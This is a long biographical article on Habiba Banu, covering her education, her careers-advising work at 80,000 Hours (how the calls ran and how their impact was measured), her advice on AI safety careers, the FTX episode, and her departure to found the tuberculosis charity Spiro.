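# Habiba Banu (Habiba Islam): her career and her advising at 80,000 Hours

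## Education and work before 80,000 Hours

Habiba Banu runs Spiro, a charity that screens the households of tuberculosis patients in Pakistan and offers preventive medicine, especially to small children. Before founding it, she was a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free advice on careers with high social impact. She used the name Habiba Islam in that job, and it appears in interviews and staff pages from 2022. Her posts since 2023 and her current profiles are under Habiba Banu.

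Several of the dates below for Banu's early career are inferences, because her profiles list her posts without years. Her later career is easy to date. Banu (2023) announced that she was leaving 80,000 Hours after three years to join Charity Entrepreneurship's summer incubator, a programme that trains and pairs founders of new charities. Banu (2026), in *Spiro*, wrote that she and Rox Heston launched the charity in November 2023 and that she later became its only chief executive.

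| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Until 2011 or 2012 (inferred) | Philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford |
| 2011 | Signs two giving pledges |
| Undated | Qualifies as a barrister, then works in consulting for four years |
| Between 2018 and mid-2020 (inferred for at least one of the two) | Senior administrator at two Oxford research institutes |
| About 2020 to 2023 | Adviser at 80,000 Hours |
| November 2023 onwards | Co-founder, later sole chief executive, of Spiro |

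### The movement she joined

Most of these organisations are part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. One of the oldest is Giving What We Can, which began in Oxford in 2009 and asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. Banu is now a trustee of its British arm. 80,000 Hours is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life, at forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. While Banu worked there, it covered a wide range of world problems. In 2025 it announced a narrower strategy, focused on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) go well.

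The early movement gave much of its attention to global poverty. Many of its members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists are especially concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and many think advanced AI is among its most likely sources. AI safety is technical work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI.

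### Oxford and the pledges

Banu described her student years in a long conversation that 80,000 Hours released in 2022 on its second podcast, *80k After Hours*. She studied hard and spent much of her remaining time organising volunteers, chiefly for Raise and Give, the charity fundraising that British students run, and for the human rights group Amnesty International. She once taught a CV-writing class at a drop-in centre for homeless people, but only one person attended, and she said she was terrible at it. She still thought, with some hedging, that such attempts had been worth making because they showed her how complicated some problems are and where she lacked the knowledge to be useful.

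The economics in her degree also changed how she valued her own time. She remembered walking twenty or thirty minutes to find a cash machine because a shop charged 50p for using a debit card. Episodes like this led her to conclude that she had "the wrong exchange rate" in her head. Paying a £2 library fine, for example, could be better than making a trip to return the book.

In her last year of university, she went to a talk on effective altruism. According to her Giving What We Can trustee profile, *Habiba Banu*, she signed both the 10% Pledge and the Further Pledge in 2011, when she first heard of the organisation at university. The talk and the signing probably happened within a few months of each other, which would mean she graduated in the summer of 2011 or 2012. The name "effective altruism" came into use only around the end of 2011, so she may have applied it to the talk later.

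The 10% Pledge commits a person to give at least a tenth of their income, for the rest of their working life, to the organisations that they believe can do the most good. The Further Pledge is much more demanding, because the signer sets an amount to live on and gives away everything above it. Someone who earns £60,000 would give £6,000 under the first pledge. Under the second, with an allowance of £25,000, they would give £35,000 (ignoring tax) and all of any later pay rise. Neither pledge is legally binding. A student who signs gives up little until they start earning a salary.

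In 2011 the main pledge was still a promise to fight poverty in the developing world, which drew her to it. In a 2022 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Habiba Islam on Planning a High-Impact Career and Ambitious Altruism*, she said that she had grown up middle-class in Britain with far more than she needed, and that this struck her as unfair to people who had never had such chances. She described her moral views as a mixture. She cared a lot about consequences, but also about justice and being a good person, and did not see total welfare as the only thing of value. She was looking back over about a decade, so this may be a tidier motive than the one she had at the time, though it does fit the pledge she signed.

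### The Bar and PwC

She then qualified as a barrister, a lawyer in England and Wales who specialises in arguing cases in court. Graduates in other subjects usually did this at the time by taking a one-year conversion course and then a year of Bar training. To practise independently, barristers must also complete a period of supervised work called pupillage. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours both list consulting next in their descriptions of her career, and neither mentions pupillage or court work.

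Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours' main podcast, identified the firm as PwC, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting companies, when he introduced her on the show in 2022. She stayed in consulting for four years, working for public bodies and non-profits. She specialised in operations, meaning how an organisation arranges its staff, money and routines.

Her profiles give no years for any of this, but the lengths fit a plausible timeline. Assuming full-time study and no gaps, a degree that ended in 2011 or 2012, followed by two years of legal training and four years of consulting, would take her to 2017 or 2018, about when one of her next two employers opened.

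### Two research institutes

She was senior administrator at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) and Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), both small groups attached to the university's Faculty of Philosophy. It is unclear from her profiles whether she held the two posts at the same time or one after the other.

The Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018 under the philosopher Hilary Greaves, worked mainly in philosophy and economics on how someone with limited resources can do the most good. In its report on the academic year 2018–19, the institute named longtermism as its main subject and summarised a paper in which Greaves and William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, defended a strong version. Strong longtermism is the thesis that, in a wide class of decisions, the option with the best expected outcome overall is among the few with the best expected effects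 on the very distant future. If so, a person could often ignore the near-term effects of a choice. Another of the institute's papers examined the objection that such remote effects may be close to impossible to predict, in which case short-term considerations would decide most questions.

FHI was older and had a broader research agenda. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Banu later criticised in public, founded it in 2005. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists four areas of research: AI safety, AI strategy (how politics and institutions will affect the development of advanced AI), dangerous pathogens, and macrostrategy (the search for considerations that determine what is at stake for humanity's future). The emphasis on AI had grown partly by accident. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that Bostrom began a book on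 existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew so large that it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). During that time, the institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers.

Banu's job was to keep these organisations running. There is no published list of her duties, but operations at GPI covered events, visitors, finances, publicity and recruitment. In 2018–19 the institute took on two postdoctoral researchers and held three workshops. It also hosted ten senior visitors, and fourteen early-career researchers came for up to eight weeks over the summer. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended about £2.4 million for GPI over five years, which the institute planned to spend on three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. Banu was already familiar with this kind of work after four years on the operations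 of public bodies and charities.

Giving What We Can describes her time at the two institutes as a period of growth. At FHI that can only have been true up to 2020, when, FHI says, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and raising funds. The faculty decided in late 2023 to let the remaining contracts lapse, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. GPI closed in July 2025. Banu had left both long before they closed. She was advising by 16 July 2020, the date of a careers call with her that one of the *Hear This Idea* hosts kept notes on.

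The work of both institutes was quite different from the focus of the 2011 poverty pledge, and in her *Hear This Idea* interview she gave some idea of how she reconciled the two. She argued that politics and business scarcely consider the interests of future generations, much as earlier societies ignored the interests of women or minorities, and that concern for justice is therefore a reason to protect future generations. She felt this most strongly about sparing future people terrible lives, for example under a permanent dictatorship. She was less sure about extinction. She thought a world in which those people got to live would be better, but she doubted that never existing would be as bad for them as some of her colleagues believed. She added that she was not a professional philosopher.

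She kept a formal tie to the Global Priorities Institute after leaving. Its *Our team* page, in a copy archived in June 2022, lists her on the Board of Advisors as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, alongside the philosophers Peter Singer and Onora O'Neill and the economist Michael Kremer. In 2022 she also sat on the board of Magnify Mentoring, a network that finds mentors for people who want to do good through their careers. It had initially focused on women, non-binary people and trans people, and at the time of the interview it was trying out admitting everyone while still giving some emphasis to under-represented groups.

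### Her verdict on the early years

Banu has said that other people could probably do better than she did. Her criticism was that consulting had given her a very general kind of career capital, the EA term for skills, credentials and connections that let a person do more good later. On Hear This Idea she recommended aiming more narrowly, for example by preparing to work on the economics of AI or to build longtermist non-profits. She reasoned that expertise takes a long time to develop, so if the world will need professors of biosecurity policy, some people have to start on that path early, and they will not if everyone talented is keeping their options open.

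One of the hosts, Luca, pointed out that a person's views or the world may change over ten years, and narrow training then loses much of its value. She agreed that this was hard. She suggested doing as much of the investigating as possible at the start, and thinking of oneself as part of a group whose members specialise in different things. A reasonable bet can then be good for the group even when it turns out badly for the person who made it.

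That is a fair reply on behalf of a community, though less reassuring to an individual, and her own career is some evidence against it. The general skills she played down were what two research institutes needed from an administrator. Ten years of training in AI economics would also have been poor preparation for running a tuberculosis charity. When she encouraged listeners to apply to be advisers, she said that almost nobody arrives with experience of the job and that she had come from consulting and operations.

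Her other regret is that she never tried research. She did well academically but never considered graduate school, and her degree was assessed entirely by exams, with no dissertation. She moved further from research each year afterwards, and four years of consulting had, as she put it, trained her to like fast-paced work. She wished someone had told her to try a research internship in the holidays, while she still had easy access to libraries and professors. She said she had never found out whether she would have been good at it.

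## How the advising calls worked and how their effect was measured

Banu started at 80,000 Hours in the first half of 2020, after Michelle Hutchinson, who ran the advising, offered her the role. In an interview in December 2019, Hutchinson said she had just hired someone who would join early the next year. *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising* (Vaidehi) doesn't name the new colleague, but it was probably Banu. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2020) listed "onboarding Habiba" among that year's aims. In December 2021, Banu wrote in *80,000 Hours wants to talk to more people than ever* that she had been on the team for over a year and a half.

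Most of the job was talking to people by video and following up over the next few months. She also matched candidates to employers and worked on small questions of strategy, such as whether to send people books before their calls. 80,000 Hours had run a headhunting programme since 2018 but paused it in January 2021. It later explained that early data had suggested advising was more cost-effective (80,000 Hours, 2025).

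Banu continued a smaller version of headhunting, which she called "mini hunts". When an organisation in EA or working on existential risk got in touch about an important vacancy, she would search the contacts database, ask colleagues for names and send a shortlist. Sometimes she also wrote to the people on it to encourage them to apply. She thought this gave much of the value of full headhunting for little of her time. One woman had read the advert for an operations job and decided she wasn't qualified. She applied after the hiring manager told her that 80,000 Hours had suggested her, and she got the job.

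### One call, step by step

People applied for a call through a form on the website, where they described their possible plans and the problems they thought most pressing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022), the team spoke to about half of those who applied in 2021, and often sent the others resources or put them in touch with someone else. In a post about the team's plans, Hutchinson and Niel Bowerman, the director of one-on-one work, said they were looking for people they would have useful things to say to. They had also tried approaching promising people who hadn't applied, but their best guess was that this worked less well, partly because an adviser who has read an application knows where to start.

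Successful applicants then filled in a second document about what they meant by "positive impact" and how they ranked the world's problems. According to Hutchinson's 2019 account, it also covered their natural skills and main uncertainties. Banu booked thirty minutes for each conversation but tried to keep the full hour free.

She started calls with cause prioritisation, which means comparing world problems to decide which most deserve a person's work. Because this is an odd way to open a careers meeting, she asked permission first. She said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people tend to look for jobs that follow from their most recent experience, so they never consider other ways of contributing. By autumn 2021 she was deliberately spending more time on this part.

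Some of the discussion was about values. Banu's usual example on Hear This Idea was climate change: one person may think that nature has worth in itself, while another worries about the people who will live through droughts and floods. Hutchinson had met people who said they cared mainly about the present, then realised that they were concerned about the climate because of later generations. The rest of the discussion was empirical. Banu liked to point out that climate change gets about a tenth as much money as American welfare, and pandemic prevention about a tenth as much as climate change. This matters because one more person may make a bigger difference where few others are working.

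She rarely went into technical philosophy. To people who wanted to read more, she suggested *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Ord argues there for the problems near the top of 80,000 Hours' own published ranking, so the book was not a neutral starting point. As a safeguard, she wanted people to reach their own view, and some did. One person she emailed a few months after their call had taken up something like the pursuit of bliss through meditation. She remembered thinking, "Good for you. Have fun."

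The call turned to jobs only after this. According to Hutchinson, an adviser spent roughly the first two thirds of the call learning about the person and the rest discussing how they could find out whether a direction suited them. Banu often recommended a "ladder of cheap tests", which started with reading about a field, then talking to people in it, trying something that takes a couple of weeks, perhaps doing an internship, and only after that taking a job. The adviser might also suggest a particular vacancy or a source of funding.

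After the calls, Banu introduced people to others who might help them. Luca, the *Hear This Idea* host, recalled that for a month after his call he spoke almost every week to someone she had put him in touch with. Hutchinson thought that introductions and specific resources probably produced most of the service's value, more than helping people weigh their options or encouraging them.

### Whom it could not help

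Banu knew most about the careers that 80,000 Hours wrote about, especially those meant to reduce existential risk, and had less to offer people with other interests. When callers already had good plans, the adviser could only tell them to go ahead, which reassured some and disappointed others. Banu told people who were struggling with their mental health to put their health first, but the advisers were not counsellors.

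The request they turned down most often was to say which option to take, and it came especially from talented young people with too many choices. Hutchinson answered that an adviser doesn't know which path is best for a near-stranger. Banu also worried that people early in their careers would accept the organisation's advice without question, and she wanted them to explore and form their own opinions. People often left the calls with more options than they had brought, which could annoy those who had hoped to rule a few out.

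### How many calls

When she recorded the podcast in autumn 2021, Banu had made about 390 calls that year. She did them in "sprints", with some very full weeks and others with no calls. The whole team made over 830 calls in 2021, its most in a single year, and was aiming for more than 1,200 in 2022. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that the team made three times as many calls in 2022 as in 2020. When Banu announced her departure in 2023, she said she had made more than 800 calls.

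### What users said

The quickest evidence came from a feedback form. Banu said that 70% of users rated the usefulness of their call at six or seven out of seven, compared with about 65% in Hutchinson's 2019 account. The advisers estimated that about 80% of their calls had probably been worth having. Both figures show that people liked the conversations, but they don't measure whether the calls changed anyone's career.

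A user survey asked about that more directly. Banu said on 80,000 Hours' second podcast that it had gone out "last year". The episode came out in 2022, but Wiblin mentions having just seen the new James Bond film at the cinema, so the conversation took place in autumn 2021 and the survey went out in 2020. Banu had been advising for less than a year by then, so the results are better evidence about the service she joined than about her own calls.

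Replies came from 175 of the more than 800 people 80,000 Hours had ever advised. About half said advising had been important in their taking a job or changing career, and 26% said it had been the most important of the organisation's services for the change. Banu read the written comments and found that 37% of respondents didn't mention their call.

She warned against applying these percentages to everyone, because people whose careers had changed were more likely to answer the survey. On the cautious assumption that nobody outside the 175 respondents benefited, half of the respondents is about 88 people, or 11% of 800, and the 26% who put advising first are about 45 people, or 6%. The true shares could be much higher, since many people ignore surveys regardless of whether their careers have changed.

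The true effects could also be lower, because respondents may give advice too much credit. People who had changed plans often told 80,000 Hours that there was a 90% chance they would otherwise be doing something else. After interviewing them at length, the staff typically cut that to about 30%. If the change is worth ten years of good work, the organisation then takes credit for three of those years instead of nine. This large correction relies on the judgement of people assessing their own employer, although it goes against their interest. The survey also asked repeatedly about harm. Open Philanthropy ran a separate survey covering many groups and passed on answers about 80,000 Hours when respondents agreed, but people with positive answers were probably more willing to agree.

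The effect was also hard to measure because careers change slowly. In 2020, staff were still discovering "plan changes" from 2017, the organisation's term for career shifts that its services helped bring about. Counts for recent years are therefore too low at first. In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours did find fewer plan changes for 2018 and 2019 than for 2017, but its leading explanation was that it had reached a large new audience by 2017 and helped the easiest cases first.

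### Was an adviser's year well spent?

80,000 Hours compared its programmes by converting plan changes into "discounted impact-adjusted peak years" (DIPYs). One DIPY is a year of high-quality work on an important problem by someone at their most productive, and the organisation set the scale so that this roughly equals a year of work by one of its own staff. An adviser who produces one DIPY a year therefore generates about as much value as the year of work they put in.

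Banu's best estimate was that each year of an adviser's work produced four to five DIPYs, which made advising perhaps as good as the podcast but not quite as good as the website. She added that the figure could be off by an order of magnitude, which matters more than the figure itself. If it is ten times too high, the true return is 0.4 to 0.5, and the adviser would have done more good in another job of the same quality. Even a fivefold overestimate would bring the return down to one or slightly less. If the figure is ten times too low, the return is 40 to 50, and 80,000 Hours should have been hiring advisers as fast as it could.

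A rough example shows why the range is so wide. Banu thought that complete changes of direction were rare, because altruistic and capable people would often have found these ideas anyway. She said that more often a call might get someone into a valuable role four or five years sooner. If a call saves four years and 80,000 Hours takes 30% of the credit, that comes to 1.2 DIPYs, ignoring any discount for time and whatever the person would have done in the meantime. Four such cases would make up an adviser's total for the year. At Banu's pace in 2021 that is about one call in a hundred, so the estimate depends heavily on a few judgements about what those people would otherwise have done.

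She concluded that the service looked good enough to expand and that nobody should put much weight on the DIPY estimate. The estimate alone doesn't justify expanding, since her margin of error includes the possibility that the service failed. The case for expanding is stronger because the calls required little from the people who took them and the introductions were clearly useful to some, but these facts don't settle whether the advisers could have done more good elsewhere.

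### The applicants they turned away

Advising takes a lot of labour, and good advisers are hard to find because they need to understand both people and a wide range of careers. The team had considered spending about twenty hours on each person instead of one, as well as fifteen-minute calls, workshops and speaking tours. Hutchinson decided against the twenty-hour format because advisers could say many of the most useful things quickly, and she thought people would do better with a mentor who knew them. So the team stayed selective, and she worried that people took being turned down as a judgment of their ability to do good.

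In a comment on the plans that Bowerman and Hutchinson posted, one reader argued that the service did slight harm overall by discouraging rival services from starting, keeping applicants waiting for a month, upsetting those it rejected and spending its time on well-connected people who needed it least. Another reader, who had grown up in a lower-middle-class family, wrote that the careers the service promoted seemed meant for graduates of elite institutions.

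Hutchinson replied that "useful things to say" included introductions, so the test should favour people who lacked contacts. She explained that the impressive job titles in the website's testimonials dated from a year or two after the calls. She mostly agreed about the rejections. She called turning people down the worst part of her job, said she had spent much of the previous year looking for an equally effective model without it, and rewrote the website's explanation of why 80,000 Hours rejected applicants. Her reply on introductions is convincing within limits, but the reader's doubt about well-connected applicants is harder to dismiss, because Banu herself said something similar, that many advisees would eventually have reached the same outcome anyway.

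### "Against Advice"

Wiblin also raised with the two advisers a philosophical objection from Agnes Callard's essay "Against Advice". As he summarised it, Callard distinguishes instructions, which are the same for everyone (such as how to get to the library), from coaching, in which someone who knows you well helps you get better at something. In her view, advice is an attempt to coach someone by giving them instructions. Because the adviser barely knows you, the result is usually a platitude such as "practise writing every day".

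Wiblin thought one-on-one calls mostly avoided this, since the advisers prepared carefully and tailored what they said. Hutchinson was less sure that the advisers knew people well enough. She compared the work to signposting, as when someone asks where to find a pretty cathedral and a person who knows the area points the way. But she thought advisers could tell young people which jobs they had a realistic chance of getting. Banu agreed that advisers seldom prescribed specific steps, but she defended the ladder of cheap tests as generic advice that is still useful.

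Hutchinson's answer is better. An hour with a stranger is not coaching in Callard's sense, but an adviser doesn't have to coach someone to introduce them to a person who does the job. Banu's ladder is defensible for a different reason. It helps people find out what suits them, so the adviser doesn't need to know already.

### The service in 2026

80,000 Hours still offers free calls, but mainly to people who work on AI or might move into it. After the organisation narrowed its strategy, Huon Porteous, then head of advising, said it would still talk to people interested in its other top problems, but that applicants who weren't primarily interested in AI would face a higher bar. The current application page, 80,000 Hours' *Talk through what's happening in AI*, says the service often looks for at least five years of work experience. According to the page, the service has advised over 8,000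 people and made over 1,500 introductions last year. The page also reports that 76% of advisees changed to higher-impact plans, but it gives no sample size, so the figure is hard to compare with the 2020 survey.

Software now does part of the screening. 80,000 Hours developed its criteria from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When the organisation is highly confident that the system's decision matches its staff's judgement, the decision can take effect without human review, though applicants may ask for another review. Anyone can also use an AI adviser without applying. It recommends jobs and reads CVs, and 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* describes it as experimental.

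The human advisors' workload has changed less. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a vacancy notice from 2026, lists 10 to 12 conversations a week and a London salary of £105,000 to £125,000. Banu's 390 calls by autumn 2021 average about ten a week. Headhunting, which she fitted in between sprints, again has its own team, and 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* lists four people on it. For applicants who find the form intimidating, the application page still links to a Twitter thread by "one of our former advisors, Habiba" about the range of people she used to talk to.

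## Advice on careers in AI safety and governance

Banu was a general adviser. She knew most about careers meant to reduce existential risk, and AI was one of several subjects within that.

Almost everything she said in public about AI careers comes from two interviews, one recorded in autumn 2021 and the other in 2022, both before the release of ChatGPT. She talked more about technical work than about governance, and her main example for governance was a lawyer.

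### Engineers who thought they needed a PhD

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin asked Banu about gaps that needed filling, and she picked machine learning research engineering. Research engineers build and run a research team's experiments on AI models. Several new AI safety projects had started that year and were short of good engineers, and she thought people hadn't realised how much good the role could do.

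Software engineers who became interested in AI safety often assumed that they had to become researchers and therefore needed a doctorate first. Banu objected that research calls for quite different skills from the ones they already had. A PhD usually takes at least three or four years, and they would spend that time becoming less specialised in what they were good at. She didn't say how many engineering jobs existed in AI safety, and a handful of new teams can't have had many.

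She gave related advice to people in consulting and other corporate jobs, who tended to underrate how useful their skills would be in policy or operations. Many were too busy to think about changing careers, as she had once been, so she suggested taking some leave or agreeing on goals with friends. She also urged people to apply for grants if the cost of retraining held them back.

### Choosing a direction

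On the podcast Hear This Idea, Banu divided a career into three stages: exploring, building skills and using them. Most people do some of each at any time, but she expected young people to explore more. Her advice to build targeted career capital, for example in the economics of AI, applies to the skill-building stage. She made an exception for anyone who could already get a junior job at an AI safety company and be the best person for it, since the job would both give them experience and do good.

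Banu's advice to start with small tests and work up to larger ones suits AI safety well, because an outsider can learn a lot before giving anything up. Someone who tries a small project and dislikes it has lost only a couple of weeks. But Banu warned that the results are easy to misread. People who disliked an internship may blame the work when the cause was something else in their lives.

She advised people to specialise as part of a group. For example, two friends may each want to work on a problem and donate to it. If both look for a fairly well-paid job that is also fairly useful, neither may achieve much. She thought it better for one to earn and donate while the other worked on the problem directly. Each friend takes a large risk by specialising, but the pair reduces its overall risk by covering both approaches.

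This works only if the friend whose bet fails doesn't bear the loss alone. When Luca asked how the community could support people who took risks and failed, Banu said she had no great ideas, but she hoped it could learn to admire a reasonable attempt, as it already admired people for changing their minds.

Some advisees told her that they accepted the case for longtermism but couldn't imagine it motivating them every day. She thought most of them were worrying too much. Few people meet those their work helps, and most jobs provide other sources of motivation, such as deadlines, colleagues and a sense of progress. She had enjoyed consulting and worked hard for her clients, even though the work had nothing to do with what she cared about morally. But she also left consulting for that reason, so her example only partly supports her reassurance.

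### Jonas and Neel

Jonas was one of the first people Banu advised. She and Hutchinson spoke to him during her work trial. He was doing a law doctorate on AI regulation and already knew Bostrom's arguments about existential risk. They introduced him to people who were setting up the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation for longtermist legal research. He became one of the main people running it, and by autumn 2021 he was also a policy intern at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

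Banu told this story on the 80,000 Hours podcast and again, without naming Jonas, on Hear This Idea, when the hosts asked for an example of a career change that the advisers had probably caused. She was also an adviser to the Legal Priorities Project, which she disclosed on the 80,000 Hours podcast as a conflict of interest. The introduction clearly mattered, but the founders were already at work and Jonas was already reading about the subject. Few people were then working on law and existential risk, so he might well have met the founders later anyway. The call may mainly have saved him time, which is what Banu thought good calls usually did.

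Her description fits Jonas Schuett, who went on to research AI regulation at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Legal Priorities Project later became the Institute for Law & AI, which has a narrower focus.

Neel had explored more widely. After graduating he did a research engineering internship at DeepMind and others in AI safety at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Humanity Institute. He also interned at the trading firm Jane Street to see whether he should earn to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate. He then chose Anthropic, a new AI company at the time, which Banu called one of the most exciting projects in AI safety.

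Banu claimed very little of the credit. She and the advisee had a follow-up call about a choice between particular internships, and she described her part as "debugging" his plan. After the call, he thought he could move some dates and perhaps create other openings through people he knew. He had already written out his considerations, ranked them and sent the document to several people for comments, including Banu. She recommended the same exercise to anyone stuck between two options.

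This was almost certainly Neel Nanda, who later left Anthropic and led a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models. His path is a good example of the value of testing several jobs before choosing one, but Banu's own account shows that it is weak evidence for the value of advising.

### Why she thought existential risk mattered

Banu felt less strongly about the enormous number of people who could live in the future, the starting point for many longtermists. Wiblin compared this future to a wonderful party that could have twice as many guests. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Banu said that she felt obliged to specific individuals and found it hard to feel obliged to someone who might never exist. She also thought that acting from kindness was valuable in itself.

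Her instinct to help the worst off first also pulled her away from longtermism, because if life keeps improving, the poorest people alive today may be among the worst-off people she could ever help.

Banu reconciled this with work on existential risk by asking who would suffer in a catastrophe. Climate change is likely to do the most harm in very poor countries that did almost nothing to cause it, and she thought people too rarely made the same point about other risks. A textile worker in Bangladesh has no part in building AI, but could suffer if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Similarly, a subsistence farmer in Kenya has no part in laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, but could suffer from its consequences.

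This argument is appealing because it counts only people alive now, so it avoids the puzzle about people who may never exist. But it leaves out the vast future populations that longtermists use to justify working on small probabilities. If only present people count, work on AI has to be compared directly with medicine and bed nets. Suppose, for illustration, that one person's career reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kall all eight billion of us by a millionth of its size. If the risk is 10%, that career saves 800 lives in expectation. If it is 0.1%, it saves eight, and a good health charity could easily save more. So the argument depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is, which Banu later changed her mind about.

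She found other reasons in Ord's *The Precipice*. One is that the end of humanity would be like a death in infancy, before a person could become what they might have been. Another is that we inherit duties from the past, so if humanity has committed terrible injustices, it has to survive to make amends. On Hear This Idea, Banu said it reassured her that several moral views supported the same work, because she wasn't certain which was right. She had liked global health for the same reason, since nearly everyone agrees that it matters. This kind of agreement shows that reducing existential risk is worth doing, but the same moral views can still disagree about whether it deserves someone's career more than global health does.

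### Ambition and Sam Bankman-Fried

Banu also encouraged people to aim higher. She recorded an audio version of "Be more ambitious", an article by 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd. Todd's central argument is that money has diminishing returns for personal happiness, but much less so for doing good. Ten billion dollars won't make anyone 10,000 times happier than a million would, so it makes little sense to gamble a comfortable life on becoming a billionaire. But for someone who plans to give the money away, ten billion may do nearly 10,000 times as much good, so a long shot can be worth taking.

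Banu suggested picturing the best realistic outcome of each option and giving it a lot of weight, as long as failure would leave you with useful skills and another chance. She said that if all the community's projects were succeeding, the community was being far too cautious.

On Hear This Idea, Banu cited as evidence what effective altruists had achieved in about ten years. Open Philanthropy had committed billions of dollars, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had quoted Ord at the United Nations. She also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a billionaire in cryptocurrency by earning to give, and said that perhaps others could do the same. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hutchinson brought him up and called his choice of business over politics "an excellent decision".

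When the hosts asked how people might misunderstand the message, Banu said to rule out projects that could make the world much worse if they went wrong.

Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) reported that the company claimed more than $24 million in donations from fees, customers and matching before it suspended its services. Some critics said that effective altruism had encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him an excuse for it. 80,000 Hours admitted in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it had held him up as a positive example, and it began removing him from its site. Later that month it also removed links to his foundation, which it had recommended as a place to work or apply for money. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

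The limit Banu had set was right, but she hadn't applied it to her own example. FTX was an exchange that held other people's money, so its failure harmed its customers, whereas earning to give had seemed to risk only the donor's chance to donate. Even before the fraud came out, her example was also poor evidence about the odds of success. One billionaire shows that the outcome is possible, but deciding whether to copy him requires knowing how many people tried and failed.

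In May 2023, 80,000 Hours explained how it had changed its advice. It now used Bankman-Fried as a warning, told readers to limit possible harm before looking for large gains, and toned down its language about maximising. It also encouraged readers slightly less to join the effective altruism community and started checking its case studies more carefully. The post linked to Banu's Twitter thread about FTX and the harm it caused, which she had written soon after the company collapsed.

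### The 2050 forecast and AI careers now

In the 2021 conversation, Banu said that callers were often surprised to hear when experts expected advanced AI. She cited a report in which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated even odds of transformative AI by 2050. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra had estimated how much computing power training such a system would take and when someone could afford it.

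That forecast is out of date. Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by August 2022. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's best human expert in any field by then. Neither number is a new median, but a 5% chance of such AI within twelve months is hard to reconcile with a median of 2050.

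Two months later, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative. She had expected that by the end of 2026 the best models would succeed half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The record in January was just under five hours. Wiblin wrote in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that by July models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. He added that these tasks are unusually tidy, and that AI still struggled with messier work such as running a shop.

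Banu told people to think in decades, and said that 80,000 Hours avoided changing its recommendations quickly because nobody can plan a career around advice that keeps changing. But in May 2026, Benjamin Todd described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how to move into work on AI risk within months. He plans for several possible futures, from human-level AI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau, and doesn't think everyone should bet on the earliest date. A new graduate gains more from waiting and training than a senior official who already has influence. But a plan to become a professor in fifteen years, which Banu could reasonably defend in 2022, now makes sense only in futures where AI develops more slowly.

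Todd also stresses that the field needs many people besides technical researchers. Many organisations say they are short of operations staff, and he sees big gaps in communications and policy. These needs seem to strengthen the case for Banu's encouragement to consultants. The advice to start with small tests and work up to larger ones also still stands, with the first few now done in evenings and weekends.

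Her advice to software engineers against spending years on a PhD is stronger if the important decisions may be made before they would finish the degree. But AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so the coding skill she told them to bring is much less scarce than it was. Todd thinks engineers who can review the models' output are busier and more valuable than ever.

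## Leaving 80,000 Hours and founding Spiro

On 16 May 2023, Banu announced on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, that she was leaving 80,000 Hours. She gave three reasons: she wanted to try being a founder, she wanted to step back from building the effective altruism community, and she had become less convinced that AI posed an existential risk.

She thought she might be good at running "something big and complicated and valuable that wouldn't exist without me", and she wanted to find out soon. Her doubts about AI explain why she pursued this ambition in health when she could have founded an AI safety organisation. She wrote that these doubts made her much more excited about biosecurity and global health, the two subjects of the incubator's summer round.

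### Stepping back from the community

FTX collapsed in November 2022, starting a difficult winter for effective altruism. By May 2023, Banu had skipped the last few main effective altruism conferences and had spent several months on work other than advising calls. She still believed in some of the movement's ideas, but she was sad that there hadn't been more discussion and change, and she wanted to help people more directly.

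She had joined two arguments on the forum that winter. One was about Nick Bostrom, founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, where she had worked. On 9 January 2023 he apologised for an email from the 1990s that contained a racial slur and a claim about race and intelligence. Banu replied that the email would have been offensive even then, that the claim was wrong, and that he had apologised defensively, without taking full responsibility. She also objected that he had ignored the history of such ideas, including about 60,000 sterilisations under American eugenics programmes.

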